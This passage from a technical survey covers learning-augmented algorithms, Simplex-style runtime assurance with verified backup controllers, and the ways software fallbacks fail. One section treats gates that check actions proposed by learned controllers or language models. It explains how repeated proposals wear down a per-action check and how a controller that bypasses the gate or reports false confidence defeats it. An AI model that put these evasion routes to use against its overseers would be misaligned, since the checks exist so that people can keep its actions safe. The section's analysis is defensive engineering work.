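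Predictive Marker, a version of the Marker algorithm, evicts the unmarked page predicted to be requested furthest in the future. If the program requests that page again in the same phase, the eviction was a mistake, and bringing the page back forces another eviction. Predictive Marker tracks the length of each chain of such evictions, and once a chain is longer than Hₖ, it chooses the remaining evictions in that chain at random. Chain length is a good monitor because it grows only when an eviction turns out to be a mistake.

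The competitive ratio is at most 2 with perfect predictions and at most 4Hₖ with arbitrary ones, which is twice the bound for Marker. For a cache of 100 pages, the worst-case bound is about 20.7 with predictions, compared with about 10.4 for Marker.

The experiments used forecasts from an existing model that nobody had tuned for the purpose. One set of requests came from check-ins on the social network BrightKite (k = 10) and the other from New York's bike-sharing scheme (k = 100). The table gives the number of misses as a multiple of the minimum possible.

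| Policy | BrightKite | Bike sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecasts | 2.049 | 2.023 |
| Least recently used | 1.280 | 1.859 |
| Marker | 1.310 | 1.869 |
| Predictive Marker | 1.266 | 1.810 |

Combined with Marker, the forecasts beat every other policy by only 1% to 3%, although they look worthless in the first row. In these runs Predictive Marker never switched to random evictions, so all of its protection came from the rule against evicting marked pages, which by itself guarantees only a ratio of k.

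A simpler approach runs a classical policy alongside the predictive one without changing either. The program simulates both on the same requests and counts how often each would have missed. In Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's version, the real cache follows one policy until that policy's count is twice the other's, then switches to the other. The real cache has at most 9 times as many misses as the better policy, including the extra misses needed to match the new policy's cache contents after each switch.

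*Better and Simpler Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (Wei, 2020) reduced the factor to 2, plus a constant, by always following whichever policy has fewer misses so far. A randomized version reduces it to 1 + ε for any small ε, plus a constant that grows as ε shrinks. Over a long run of requests, the guarantee then increases misses by only a small fraction. Ski rental seems to differ because the skier makes a single purchase that can't be reversed, while a cache makes thousands of small decisions, which leaves time to find out which policy is better. *Learning-Augmented Online Caching* (2024) has since improved the bounds for following the forecasts, and whether they can be improved further is still open.

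### The learned Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a browser's list of dangerous web addresses. It consists of an array of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. To add an address, the program uses the hash functions to pick positions in the array and sets those bits to 1. To look up an address, it checks the positions for that address and reports a match if all the bits are 1. Bits never go back to 0, so the filter can't miss an address on the list. It sometimes reports a match for an address that isn't on the list, because other entries have set the same bits.

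A learned Bloom filter puts a trained model in front of a small backup Bloom filter. The model scores each address, and a score above some threshold counts as "yes". The backup stores exactly the listed addresses that the model misses, and it checks every address the model rejects. Every listed address therefore either scores above the threshold or is in the backup, so the filter has no false negatives, however bad the model is.

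*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), by Kraska and colleagues, introduced the design and tested it on data from Google's transparency report. The design used 36% less memory than an ordinary filter at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 15% less at 0.1%. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020), a survey by Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, estimates that if the model recognizes about half of the set, the backup can be roughly half the size of a full filter. The design then saves memory only if the model is smaller than the space this frees.

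The backup restores only one of the two guarantees. An ordinary filter has nearly the same false-positive rate for any set of queries chosen without knowledge of its hash functions, but a learned filter's rate can change with the queries. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) gives an example in which the possible entries are the numbers up to a million. The set contains 500 random numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 and 500 from elsewhere. The model answers "yes" to everything between 1,000 and 2,000, including about 500 numbers that are not in the set. If queries are spread evenly over the whole million, the model wrongly accepts about 0.05% of them. If they are spread over the first 100,000 numbers, it wrongly accepts about 0.5%, and if they all fall between 1,000 and 2,000, it accepts every one.

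Tests predict the false-positive rate well only if later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Mitzenmacher points out that in security applications the queries may well resemble the stored set. The model tends to misclassify harmless addresses that look like dangerous ones, and these errors never reach the backup.

### Sharp losses from small errors

Consistency and robustness measure an algorithm's performance under perfect and arbitrarily bad predictions, but most real predictions are slightly wrong. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error can raise its ratio to the robustness bound.

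Their clearest example is the search along a line for a target at an unknown distance in an unknown direction, the two-path case of Kao and colleagues' robot. The robot achieves its worst-case factor of 9 by doubling the distance at each turn. Given a predicted position, the searcher can keep doubling but scale the distances so that one turn falls exactly there. If the target is at the predicted spot, 100 meters away, the searcher walks 300 meters. If it is a centimeter further on, the searcher turns back just short of it, goes 200 meters in the other direction, and walks about 900 meters in total before finding it. This strategy has a consistency of 3 and a robustness of 9, and no deterministic strategy improves on one number without worsening the other. But if the prediction is slightly wrong, the strategy guarantees only a factor of 9, which the searcher could have had without a prediction.

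The remedy is to aim a random distance beyond the predicted position. In one setting of Benomar and Perchet's formula, this raises the expected ratio for a perfect prediction from 3 to at most 3.5. The expected ratio stays below 4 if the prediction falls 1% short, and the limit of 9 still holds.

Brittleness also affects other problems. In one-max search, a seller sees prices one at a time and must accept one when it appears. Experiments in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) found that an algorithm with the best possible trade-off lost much of its performance at arbitrarily small errors, while a modified version declined gradually. For the related problem of selling a little at a time, Benomar and Perchet cite a proof that every algorithm with an optimal trade-off is brittle. Kumar and colleagues' ski-rental rule is not brittle,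 because its bound rises gradually with the error. But even in ski rental, Benomar and Perchet show that making the decline as smooth as possible worsens average performance.

An optimal pair of consistency and robustness is therefore a doubtful basis for choosing an algorithm. In *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) propose instead comparing algorithms by their performance over the whole range of prediction errors.

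### Predictions that state their own uncertainty

The parameter λ sets one level of trust for all predictions, although many models can output a confidence level for each one. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) uses these confidence levels in ski rental. Its model outputs v, the probability that the season will last longer than b days. The paper assumes that v is calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the seasons with v = 0.9 last longer than b days.

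Suppose the skier buys after k days, with k less than b. In a long season the ratio is 1 + k/b, and in a short one it is at most 1 + b/k. The expected ratio is then at most

1 + v·k/b + (1 − v)·b/k.

The best choice is k = b√((1 − v)/v), which gives an expected ratio of at most 1 + 2√(v(1 − v)). Waiting until day b gives at most 1 + v, which is lower when v is below 0.8. The skier should therefore ignore the prediction unless a long season is at least 80% likely. With b = 100 and v = 0.9, the skier rents for about 33 days and the expected ratio is at most 1.6. With v = 0.99, the skier rents for about 10 days and the ratio is at most 1.2. For any v, the better of the two strategies has an expected ratio of at most 1.8, compared with the 2 that a deterministic rule can guarantee without predictions.

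That is an average over the seasons for which the model is calibrated, and it does not limit the loss in any one season. If v is 1 and the season ends almost at once, the ratio is unbounded. Shen and colleagues bound it by assuming that v may be off by some amount α. Robustness is then about 11 when α is 0.01 and about 4.3 when α is 0.1. When α is at least one third, the rule always waits until day b and robustness is 2. A larger α also raises the bound on the expected ratio, so calibration improves the average but does not remove the trade-off between average and worst case.

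An earlier method used conformal prediction, which outputs a range that contains the true season length with a stated probability. Shen and colleagues prove that calibrated probabilities can be more useful when seasons vary widely for reasons the model can't observe. The range then has to be very wide, while a probability of 0.85 still affects the decision. Kang, Park and Fan (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions*, keep a full probability distribution over the season's length and update it as the days pass. Their guarantees depend on the distribution the skier starts with, so a poor starting guess weakens them.

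### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that the algorithm is given the correct costs. The ski-rental rule uses the price b to set the purchase day, so a skier who is mistaken about the price will buy on the wrong day even if the prediction is perfect. The combined caching policies rely on counting misses.

Calculating the ratios also requires knowing the best possible result. In ski rental, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and b. For a cache, anyone can work out the fewest possible misses afterwards from the list of requests. The algorithms don't need to know this optimum while they run, but if it couldn't be computed, nobody could check how close an algorithm had come to it or how much of a poor result was due to the prediction.

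Running a classical policy alongside also requires the program to count the misses of a policy it isn't following. It can do this because Lykouris and Vassilvitskii fix the sequence of requests in advance, so the requests don't depend on what is in the cache. A shop that tries one pricing policy can't count the sales it would have made under another, because different prices would have attracted different customers.

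Finally, the loss at each step has a known limit. A wrong eviction causes one extra miss at a time, and a day's rent costs 1. The skier's limit of 299 is 199 days' rent plus the purchase price. If a rented ski could break on any day and cause an injury costing 100,000, that limit would be wrong from the first day for any choice of λ.

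## Runtime assurance: a verified backup controller behind an unverified one

Runtime assurance is the engineering term for hybrid designs that keep a physical system safe while it is running. Switching to the fallback too late is more serious in these systems than in a sorting routine, where it only loses time, because a car whose backup controller brakes too late may hit something.

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), Crenshaw calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

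### Sha's Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports that its original purpose was to let engineers safely test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is simple but takes quadratic time, and want to use a faster, more complicated program that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A timer limits how long it may run, and a checker goes through the output once to see whether the items are in order. If the fast program runs out of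 time or gets the order wrong, bubble sort sorts the items instead.

The output is then correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could replace that program. Sha's design requires only a correct bubble sort, a correct checker and a reliable way to confine the fast program, whereas introsort requires both of its sorting methods to be correct.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no practical way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex instead predicts the state the command would lead to, and its monitor rejects the command if the backup might be unable to stabilize the system from there. Otherwise the monitor lets the command through, even if a better one exists, so a car with such a monitor could still take a wrong turn or waste fuel.

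Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and optimizes flight over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilize.

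### When the backup has to take over

A backup can guarantee safety only from certain states, which make up its recoverable region. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define this region as the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- the set contains no unsafe state;
- if the backup acts in any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

The switch rule must hand control to the backup whenever the main controller's next action would take the system out of this region. The system starts inside the region, and at each step either the main controller's action or the backup's keeps it there. Since the region contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so that controller can be a neural network, a person or a faulty program.

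Suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle, and its backup can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), or 40 m. But switching at 40 m is too late if the monitor makes a decision only every 0.1 s and the main controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² in between. Before the next decision, the car could

- travel 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m, and
- reach 20.2 m/s, which raises the stopping distance to 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m.

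The backup must therefore take over when the gap shrinks to about 42.8 m. If the monitor delayed the switch at 42 m until the next decision, the car could end up 39.99 m from the obstacle when it needed 40.80 m to stop, and would hit it at about 2.9 m/s. The threshold rises to about 54 m with a decision every half second and 69 m with one every second.

This calculation assumes that the main controller will issue the worst possible command. A monitor that checks the proposed command can wait longer before switching to the backup. The threshold is 42 m if the command is to hold the current speed and 40 m if it is to brake fully. Phan and colleagues describe both approaches and a third, for systems whose response is uncertain, that computes every state the system could reach within one step.

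All these thresholds depend on the mathematical model of the car. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it will hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s even if the monitor switches to the backup at 42.8 m, as its designers intended.

For most systems, the recoverable region is harder to calculate than a braking distance. Nesti and colleagues worked with a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep balanced upright. For a system this simple, standard methods from control theory give a region certain to lie inside the true one. An estimate that is too small is safe but makes the monitor switch more often than necessary. Nesti and colleagues also tested a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Equations that cover every danger such a vehicle might meet are difficult to write, so they set limits on its speed and distance from obstacles instead.

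### Keeping the backup out of reach

The backup also has to work at the moment when the main controller fails. Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify:

- faults in the unverified software can't corrupt the backup or the software that manages the switch;
- the backup always runs on time;
- the backup works correctly despite every fault that the design allows for.

Nesti and colleagues show how much work the first two can take when the main controller is a neural network. These networks usually run on a large operating system such as Linux, with many third-party libraries that an attacker could exploit. Hardware accelerators reduce the networks' average response time but make delays less predictable.

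Nesti and colleagues divide a single chip between two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network, and the other handles the sensors, motors, monitor and backup, so the network can't move anything by itself. The backup can take over if the network issues a dangerous command or responds too late. In their tests on a pendulum and a rover, the backup helped prevent failures caused by the network.

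### Neural and black-box Simplex

In the original form of Simplex, the backup stays in control once it takes over. That may be fine for landing a damaged aircraft, but a delivery robot is of little use if one bad command stops it permanently.

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the neural controller after the backup has taken over. While the backup is in charge, the neural controller continues to propose actions, and a simulation predicts where each would lead. The neural controller trains on the results, with a large penalty for any action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. It regains control when a simulation of the next several steps shows no need to switch to the backup again, or when the system is far enough from the region's boundary.

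According to Phan and colleagues, a badly chosen rule for giving control back can't make the system unsafe, because the monitor still checks each action. But it can cause frequent switching between the controllers, and Nesti and colleagues warn that switching can make a system unstable if designers don't handle it properly. The safety proof rules out that instability only if the recoverable region accounts for everything that matters about the system's motion.

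*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) replaces the abrupt switch with a weighted sum of the two controllers' commands. This can make the transition smoother, but the simple safety proof no longer applies. For example, if one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the weighted sum may steer the vehicle into the tree.

Black-box Simplex (Mehmood et al., 2022) removes the need to verify the backup in advance. At every step, the backup produces a plan that begins with the main controller's next action and ends in a state where the system can remain safe, such as parked, for a car. The monitor checks the whole plan. If the plan passes, the system takes the first action and stores the rest. If it fails, the system carries out the remainder of the last plan that passed.

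A poor backup controller leads to more rejected plans, but it can't cause an accident if the check is correct. The monitor needs much more computation while the system is running, because at each step it checks a whole sequence of actions instead of comparing one state with a precomputed boundary.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trying actions, some of which may be dangerous. A shield blocks or changes dangerous actions before they take effect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shielding from switching, in which the backup takes full control, and suggests combining them, with a shield for isolated bad actions and a switch for more serious failures.

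A shield can keep training safe without teaching the program to act safely on its own. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms, training each for a million time steps. In one version, the backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and the program learned from the replacement as if it had chosen that action itself. In the other, the program received a penalty for an unrecoverable action, and the backup brought the trial to a safe end.

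They then ran the trained controllers from 1,000 random starting states and ended a run as soon as the controller chose an unrecoverable action. The controllers that had learned from replacements chose such an action in every run, while those that had received penalties never did. With a working shield, both kinds would have been safe, but the first would have needed it constantly. The experiment covers only one simple system, and a shield that replaces an action could also give the controller a penalty.

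### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

People can be the unverified component too. Sha's example is a patient who presses a button to get more morphine after surgery. The pump must stay safe however the patient uses the button.

On the F-16 fighter, the unverified component is the pilot, who may become disoriented or pass out in a hard turn. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using in 2014, continuously predicts the path the F-16 would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up sharply. It compares this path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

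Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that intervened early would get in their way, and they might switch it off. The system's designers put avoiding harm and avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions, so it waits until almost the last moment at which the maneuver would still work.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. Such cases are good evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system maneuvers needlessly or fails to prevent a crash. The design also depends on an accurate map and an aircraft that can still carry out the maneuver.

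### What needless switching costs

A backup that takes over too readily can make a safe system nearly useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, measured this effect in a driving simulator. The paper's safety layer monitors a learned driving system and detects obstacles with a laser scanner. The detector is guaranteed to find any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. This guarantee determines the maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as dangerous, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

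Bansal and colleagues made the learned system ignore a stationary obstacle in either the car's lane or a neighboring one. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
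| With safety layer and lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The basic safety layer prevented every collision, but it stopped the car in nine of ten runs in which the obstacle was not in the way. The third design takes lane positions from the learned system and only eases off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane. Both tests ended each run as soon as the car stopped, so they didn't measure whether it could have continued.

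Bansal and colleagues also tried letting the driving software correct itself. The safety layer sent the missed obstacle's location to a route planner, then checked the planner's new path. In a different simulator, this allowed the car to complete 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane.

Using lane information makes the safety layer depend on part of the system it is meant to guard against. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car needs correct lane detection anyway, and because faults in lane detection don't spread to the learned obstacle detector. If both detectors fail at once, the design is riskier than the basic safety layer but no riskier than the learned system alone. In the experiment, one end-to-end model produced both outputs, so some unusual inputs might well cause errors in both. The tests also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles.

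Switching to the backup controller more often doesn't necessarily give more protection. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty commands that were safe for the moment but could ruin its mission. Some made the car skip a required checkpoint, some led it into a restricted zone, and others used too much of its fuel budget. They ran each monitor 108 times.

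| Monitor | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 1.4 |
| Collision-avoidance software | 40% | 49.6 |
| Current mission state | 44% | 30.3 |
| Predicted driving safety | 48% | 2.8 |
| Predicted driving safety and mission state | 73% | 5.4 |

The margins of error are about 9 percentage points, so only the last monitor clearly did better than no monitor. Simplex did not detect the mission faults because its safety condition covered only matters such as collisions. The monitor of the current mission state detected many of the faults, but often too late to save the mission. The last monitor predicted the mission's future, so it could reject commands earlier, much as the car's monitor has to act at 42.8 m. Tsai and Hariri designed both the faults and the monitor meant to detect them, so its advantage may be smaller for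 other kinds of faults.

### Trying until something passes

Standard Simplex considers one proposed action at a time, but many newer systems generate several candidates or try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) study how this affects the safety guarantee in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a September preprint labelled "Draft v0.5" that contains theorems but no experiments. The component that proposes actions can be a language model, a learned controller or anything else. Alignment researchers have suggested similar gatekeepers for advanced AI.

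Suppose that a gate tests each proposed action separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one with probability 0.05. If every proposal is unsafe and the test errors are independent, the probability that the gate admits at least one of k proposals is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

The probability that the gate wrongly accepts at least one proposal is 0.40 for 10 proposals and 0.92 for 50. This can happen even if the component making the proposals isn't malicious, as long as it keeps trying until something passes. Independent attempts, which make solver restarts effective, are a problem here because each one is another chance for the gate to wrongly accept a proposal.

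The increase depends on how the errors are related. If one faulty sensor reading causes them all, the gate makes the same decision every time and the probability stays at 0.05. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, so the probabilities add up, reaching 0.5 after 10 proposals and 1 after 20. A second attempt is harmless only if the check never admits an unsafe action, which Bansal and colleagues assume of theirs.

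### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues solve this by certifying a whole set of actions at each step. The system carries out a proposed action if it is in the set and otherwise uses the fallback. An unsafe proposal can then get through only if the set contains an unsafe action. The number of proposals no longer matters, because the probability that the set contains an unsafe action already accounts for every action in it.

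Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe action. Let η be the certificate's residual risk, which is the probability that the safety argument fails even though the gate has made no mistake. Over T steps,

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

A violation requires either a failed certificate or a bad set at some step. The bound adds the probabilities of all these events, so it doesn't require them to be independent. It also holds whatever component makes the proposals, even an adversary that knows the true state of the system and can see the certified set. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the proposing component without repeating the safety argument. A bad replacement will make the system use its fallback more often, but the bound will stay the same.

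Wan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a limit on the probability of executing an unsafe proposal holds for every possible source, it must also limit the probability of certifying a bad set. Testing actions one by one controls a different probability. In the theorem, an "unsafe" action is one that the safety argument doesn't cover, so it may be harmless.

The sum can grow quickly. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep their total risk below 1 in 1,000, the average risk per decision has to be below 1 in 36 million. With a risk of 0.05 per decision, the bound reaches 1 after 20 decisions, so it no longer guarantees anything.

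One way to avoid this growth is to confine the uncertainty to the estimate of the system's state. The gate tracks a range of possible states and uses a fixed calculation to admit only actions that are safe in all of them. If the range includes the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ, the risk of a violation is at most Γ + η, however many steps there are. For example, if the estimated gap ahead of a car is between 43 and 50 m, the gate would have to treat it as 43 m.

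The range has to contain the true values of all measurements at once. If a system has 13 measurements, each with an independent 95% interval, the probability that all 13 intervals contain their true values is 51%. More accurate sensors allow narrower ranges, so the gate can admit more actions at the same level of risk.

### Situations that look alike

No gate can make up for information its sensors don't provide. Suppose a cardboard box is on the road. Driving over it is safe if it is empty and dangerous if it is full of bricks, but the car's sensors can't detect what is inside.

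Let α be the probability that the gate certifies an unsafe action when the box is full, and β the probability that it refuses to let the car drive on when the box is empty. Let δ measure how well the gate can tell the two situations apart. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any observable event in the two cases, so it is 0 if the boxes look identical and 1 if the gate can always distinguish them. Wan and colleagues prove that

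α + β + δ ≥ 1.

When the box is full, the gate lets the car drive on with probability at most α. When the box is empty, that probability is higher by at most δ, so it is at most α + δ. It equals 1 − β by definition, which proves the inequality.

If full and empty boxes look identical and the gate fails to stop the car for at most 1% of full ones, it must also stop the car for at least 99% of empty ones. If δ is 0.3, it must still stop for at least 69%. The gate can't be both reliable and useful here, and neither a better planner nor more proposals would help. Looking for longer helps only if the extra observations reveal a difference between full and empty boxes.

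The car can still be safe if engineers keep boxes off the road, for example by using a fenced test track. The car could also change lanes, which is safe whatever the box contains. If no such action is available, the gate can use the fallback, though the car will sometimes stop needlessly.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantees of Simplex and of Wan and colleagues' gate depend on four main assumptions:

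- Engineers have a model of the system that correctly predicts the effects of its actions, or at least sets reliable limits on them. The car with wet brakes violates this assumption.
- They have stated a safety condition that covers the harm they want to prevent, and the monitor can check it in time. Zheng and colleagues point out that some conditions depend on hidden physical states or future behavior, and that others take too long to evaluate. Setting a threshold from test results doesn't turn it into a formal guarantee.
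- A valid fallback is available whenever the monitor may need it, and it can keep the system safe for as long as necessary. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.
- The main controller has no way around the gate. If it can send commands directly to the motors with probability p, the gate has no control over what happens in those cases. A rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence is also a way around it, because a faulty or hostile controller could report high confidence every time.

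## How fallbacks fail

Engineers must verify the backup in a Simplex controller before relying on it, but most software fallbacks are never verified this way. They run rarely, usually while something else is going wrong, and they often share a database, a specification or some code with the main method. Some engineers have concluded that such a fallback is more likely to cause trouble than to prevent it.

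### The Amazon outage

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, explains in the AWS article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks in services that run across many machines. He defines a fallback as a different mechanism for getting the same result. He prefers "failover", which means repeating the operation on another copy of the same system.

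His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's retail site had started to show how quickly each product could ship. At first, the web servers queried a supply-chain database directly for this data, but some pages listed 25 or more products, and the database couldn't keep up. The team therefore gave each web server a cache, which ran as a separate process. If the cache failed, the web server went back to querying the database.

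The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every web server queried the database, and the load locked it up. The web server processes were all waiting for the database, so none could serve a page, and the whole site went down. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database and stopped worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping estimates.

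Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give round figures for a system of this type. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them. If 100 web servers share that traffic, the load on the database rises by 9% when one server loses its cache and tenfold when all of them do. Disabling one cache in a test would probably have revealed no problem, and Gabrielson says the same of such a test at Amazon.

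He also thinks the fallback was illogical. The team added the cache because the database was too slow to answer every query, then relied on the database to answer every query when the cache failed. *Modes Considered Harmful*, a 2006 essay from an internal Amazon blog, had called this a common fallacy, because a method that is too slow in normal conditions will also be too slow when something has broken.

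That argument would also rule out introsort, whose fallback, heapsort, is too slow to use on every list but does no harm on one list in several thousand. A slow fallback works as long as few requests need it at once. Amazon's fallback failed because all the requests needed it at the same time.

The "code rot" described in the essay is a wider problem. Code that last ran six months ago may no longer work because the disk has since filled up, a configuration file has gone missing or a change elsewhere has broken it. The conditions that trigger a fallback are also hard to reproduce. Gabrielson imagines a program that calls a second memory allocator when the usual one fails. By then the machine is probably out of memory, and a test would have to create that shortage at exactly the right moment.

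Gabrielson writes from long experience, but he doesn't count how often fallbacks have helped or harmed. When a fallback works, there is rarely an incident report, so a history of outages probably makes fallbacks look worse than they are.

### A 31-year-old bug in a sorting fallback

glibc is the C library used by most Linux systems. Despite its name, its qsort function normally used merge sort, which takes N log N time but needs a temporary copy of the list. If the copy would have been too large, or the request for memory failed, qsort used quicksort, which sorts in place. The fallback protected programs from a shortage of memory, although its running time had a worse guarantee than the main method's.

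Qualys' *Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()* (January 2024) disclosed that glibc's quicksort could corrupt memory. The quicksort finished with an insertion sort, which moved each item toward the front until it met one that was no larger. To avoid a check at every step, the code first put the smallest item at the front, where it was supposed to stop all the others.

This works only if the comparison function is consistent. Many programmers compare two integers by returning a − b, which overflows if the difference doesn't fit in 32 bits. The function can then rank an item below the smallest one, and the insertion sort continues past the start of the list, reading and overwriting whatever memory is there.

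Qualys ran a program with such a comparison function in a loop, and it didn't crash. When they restricted its memory so that qsort had to use the fallback, it crashed almost immediately. The bug was in every release from at least September 1992 to the then-current version 2.38. Someone with an account on the machine could easily cause the memory shortage, but doing so over a network was harder. Qualys didn't look for real programs that an attacker could exploit, so the practical danger is unclear.

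glibc's security team blamed the calling programs. The C standard doesn't define what qsort does with an inconsistent comparison function, so in the team's view any vulnerability report should name the program that supplied one. They did accept that the bug was a "quality of implementation issue". Their reading of the standard is correct, but the main method had tolerated the same mistake. A program could run for years without crashing and then corrupt its memory the first time the machine ran short.

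By the time Qualys reported the bug, glibc's developers had already fixed it while replacing merge sort with introsort. Qualys suspects they noticed it because the insertion sort no longer needed a memory failure to run. In January 2024 the developers went back to merge sort, with heapsort as the new fallback. Solar Designer (2024), replying to Qualys on a security mailing list, found that one of glibc's tests called the new heapsort directly, but the others called qsort in the ordinary way and so never reached the fallback. Solar Designer suggested running those tests a second time with a memory limit of zero.

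### The arithmetic of correlated failure

Suppose that a main method fails once in 1,000 uses, and so does its fallback. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If the fallback fails in a tenth of the cases in which the main method has failed, both fail together once in 10,000 uses, which is 100 times as often. In general,

P(both fail) = P(main method fails) × P(fallback fails, given that the main method has failed).

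This formula doesn't include the fallback's overall failure rate. In the example, one in ten of the fallback's failures coincides with a failure of the main method. If engineers fixed the other nine tenths, the fallback would fail once in 10,000 uses instead of once in 1,000, but both methods would still fail together once in 10,000 uses.

Independence is a strong assumption, since the same hard input, attack or power cut may affect both.

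Testing rarely settles whether a fallback fails independently of the method it backs up. To be 95% confident that two components fail together less than once in a million uses, engineers need about 3 million realistic uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical software requires. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to treat it as an axiom.

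### Independently written programs

Researchers can test whether components fail independently when failure rates are ordinary. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this for N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each answer. All the versions run every time, so none is strictly a fallback, but the method relies on the same hope that separately built components will rarely fail together.

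Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide, from simulated radar points, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with a reference program's. Six versions never failed, and every other version was right more than 99% of the time.

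At least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that there would be about 127 such inputs if the versions failed independently. On each of two inputs, eight versions failed.

The shared mistakes occurred at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot to test for 180 degrees.

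Supporters of N-version programming blamed the students' methods and the amount of testing. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that a NASA study, which used 20 versions and a method close to the one the critics recommended, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that voting was useless. Their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and majority votes of three versions failed on only 0.004%. Given the individual failure rates, votes of independent versions would have failed on about 0.0001%.

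*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Agents from several companies wrote 48 programs, in three programming languages, that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Some programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

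Majority votes of three programs lowered the mean number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the mean for single programs would have been about 173. Voting works well against one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### Ariane 501

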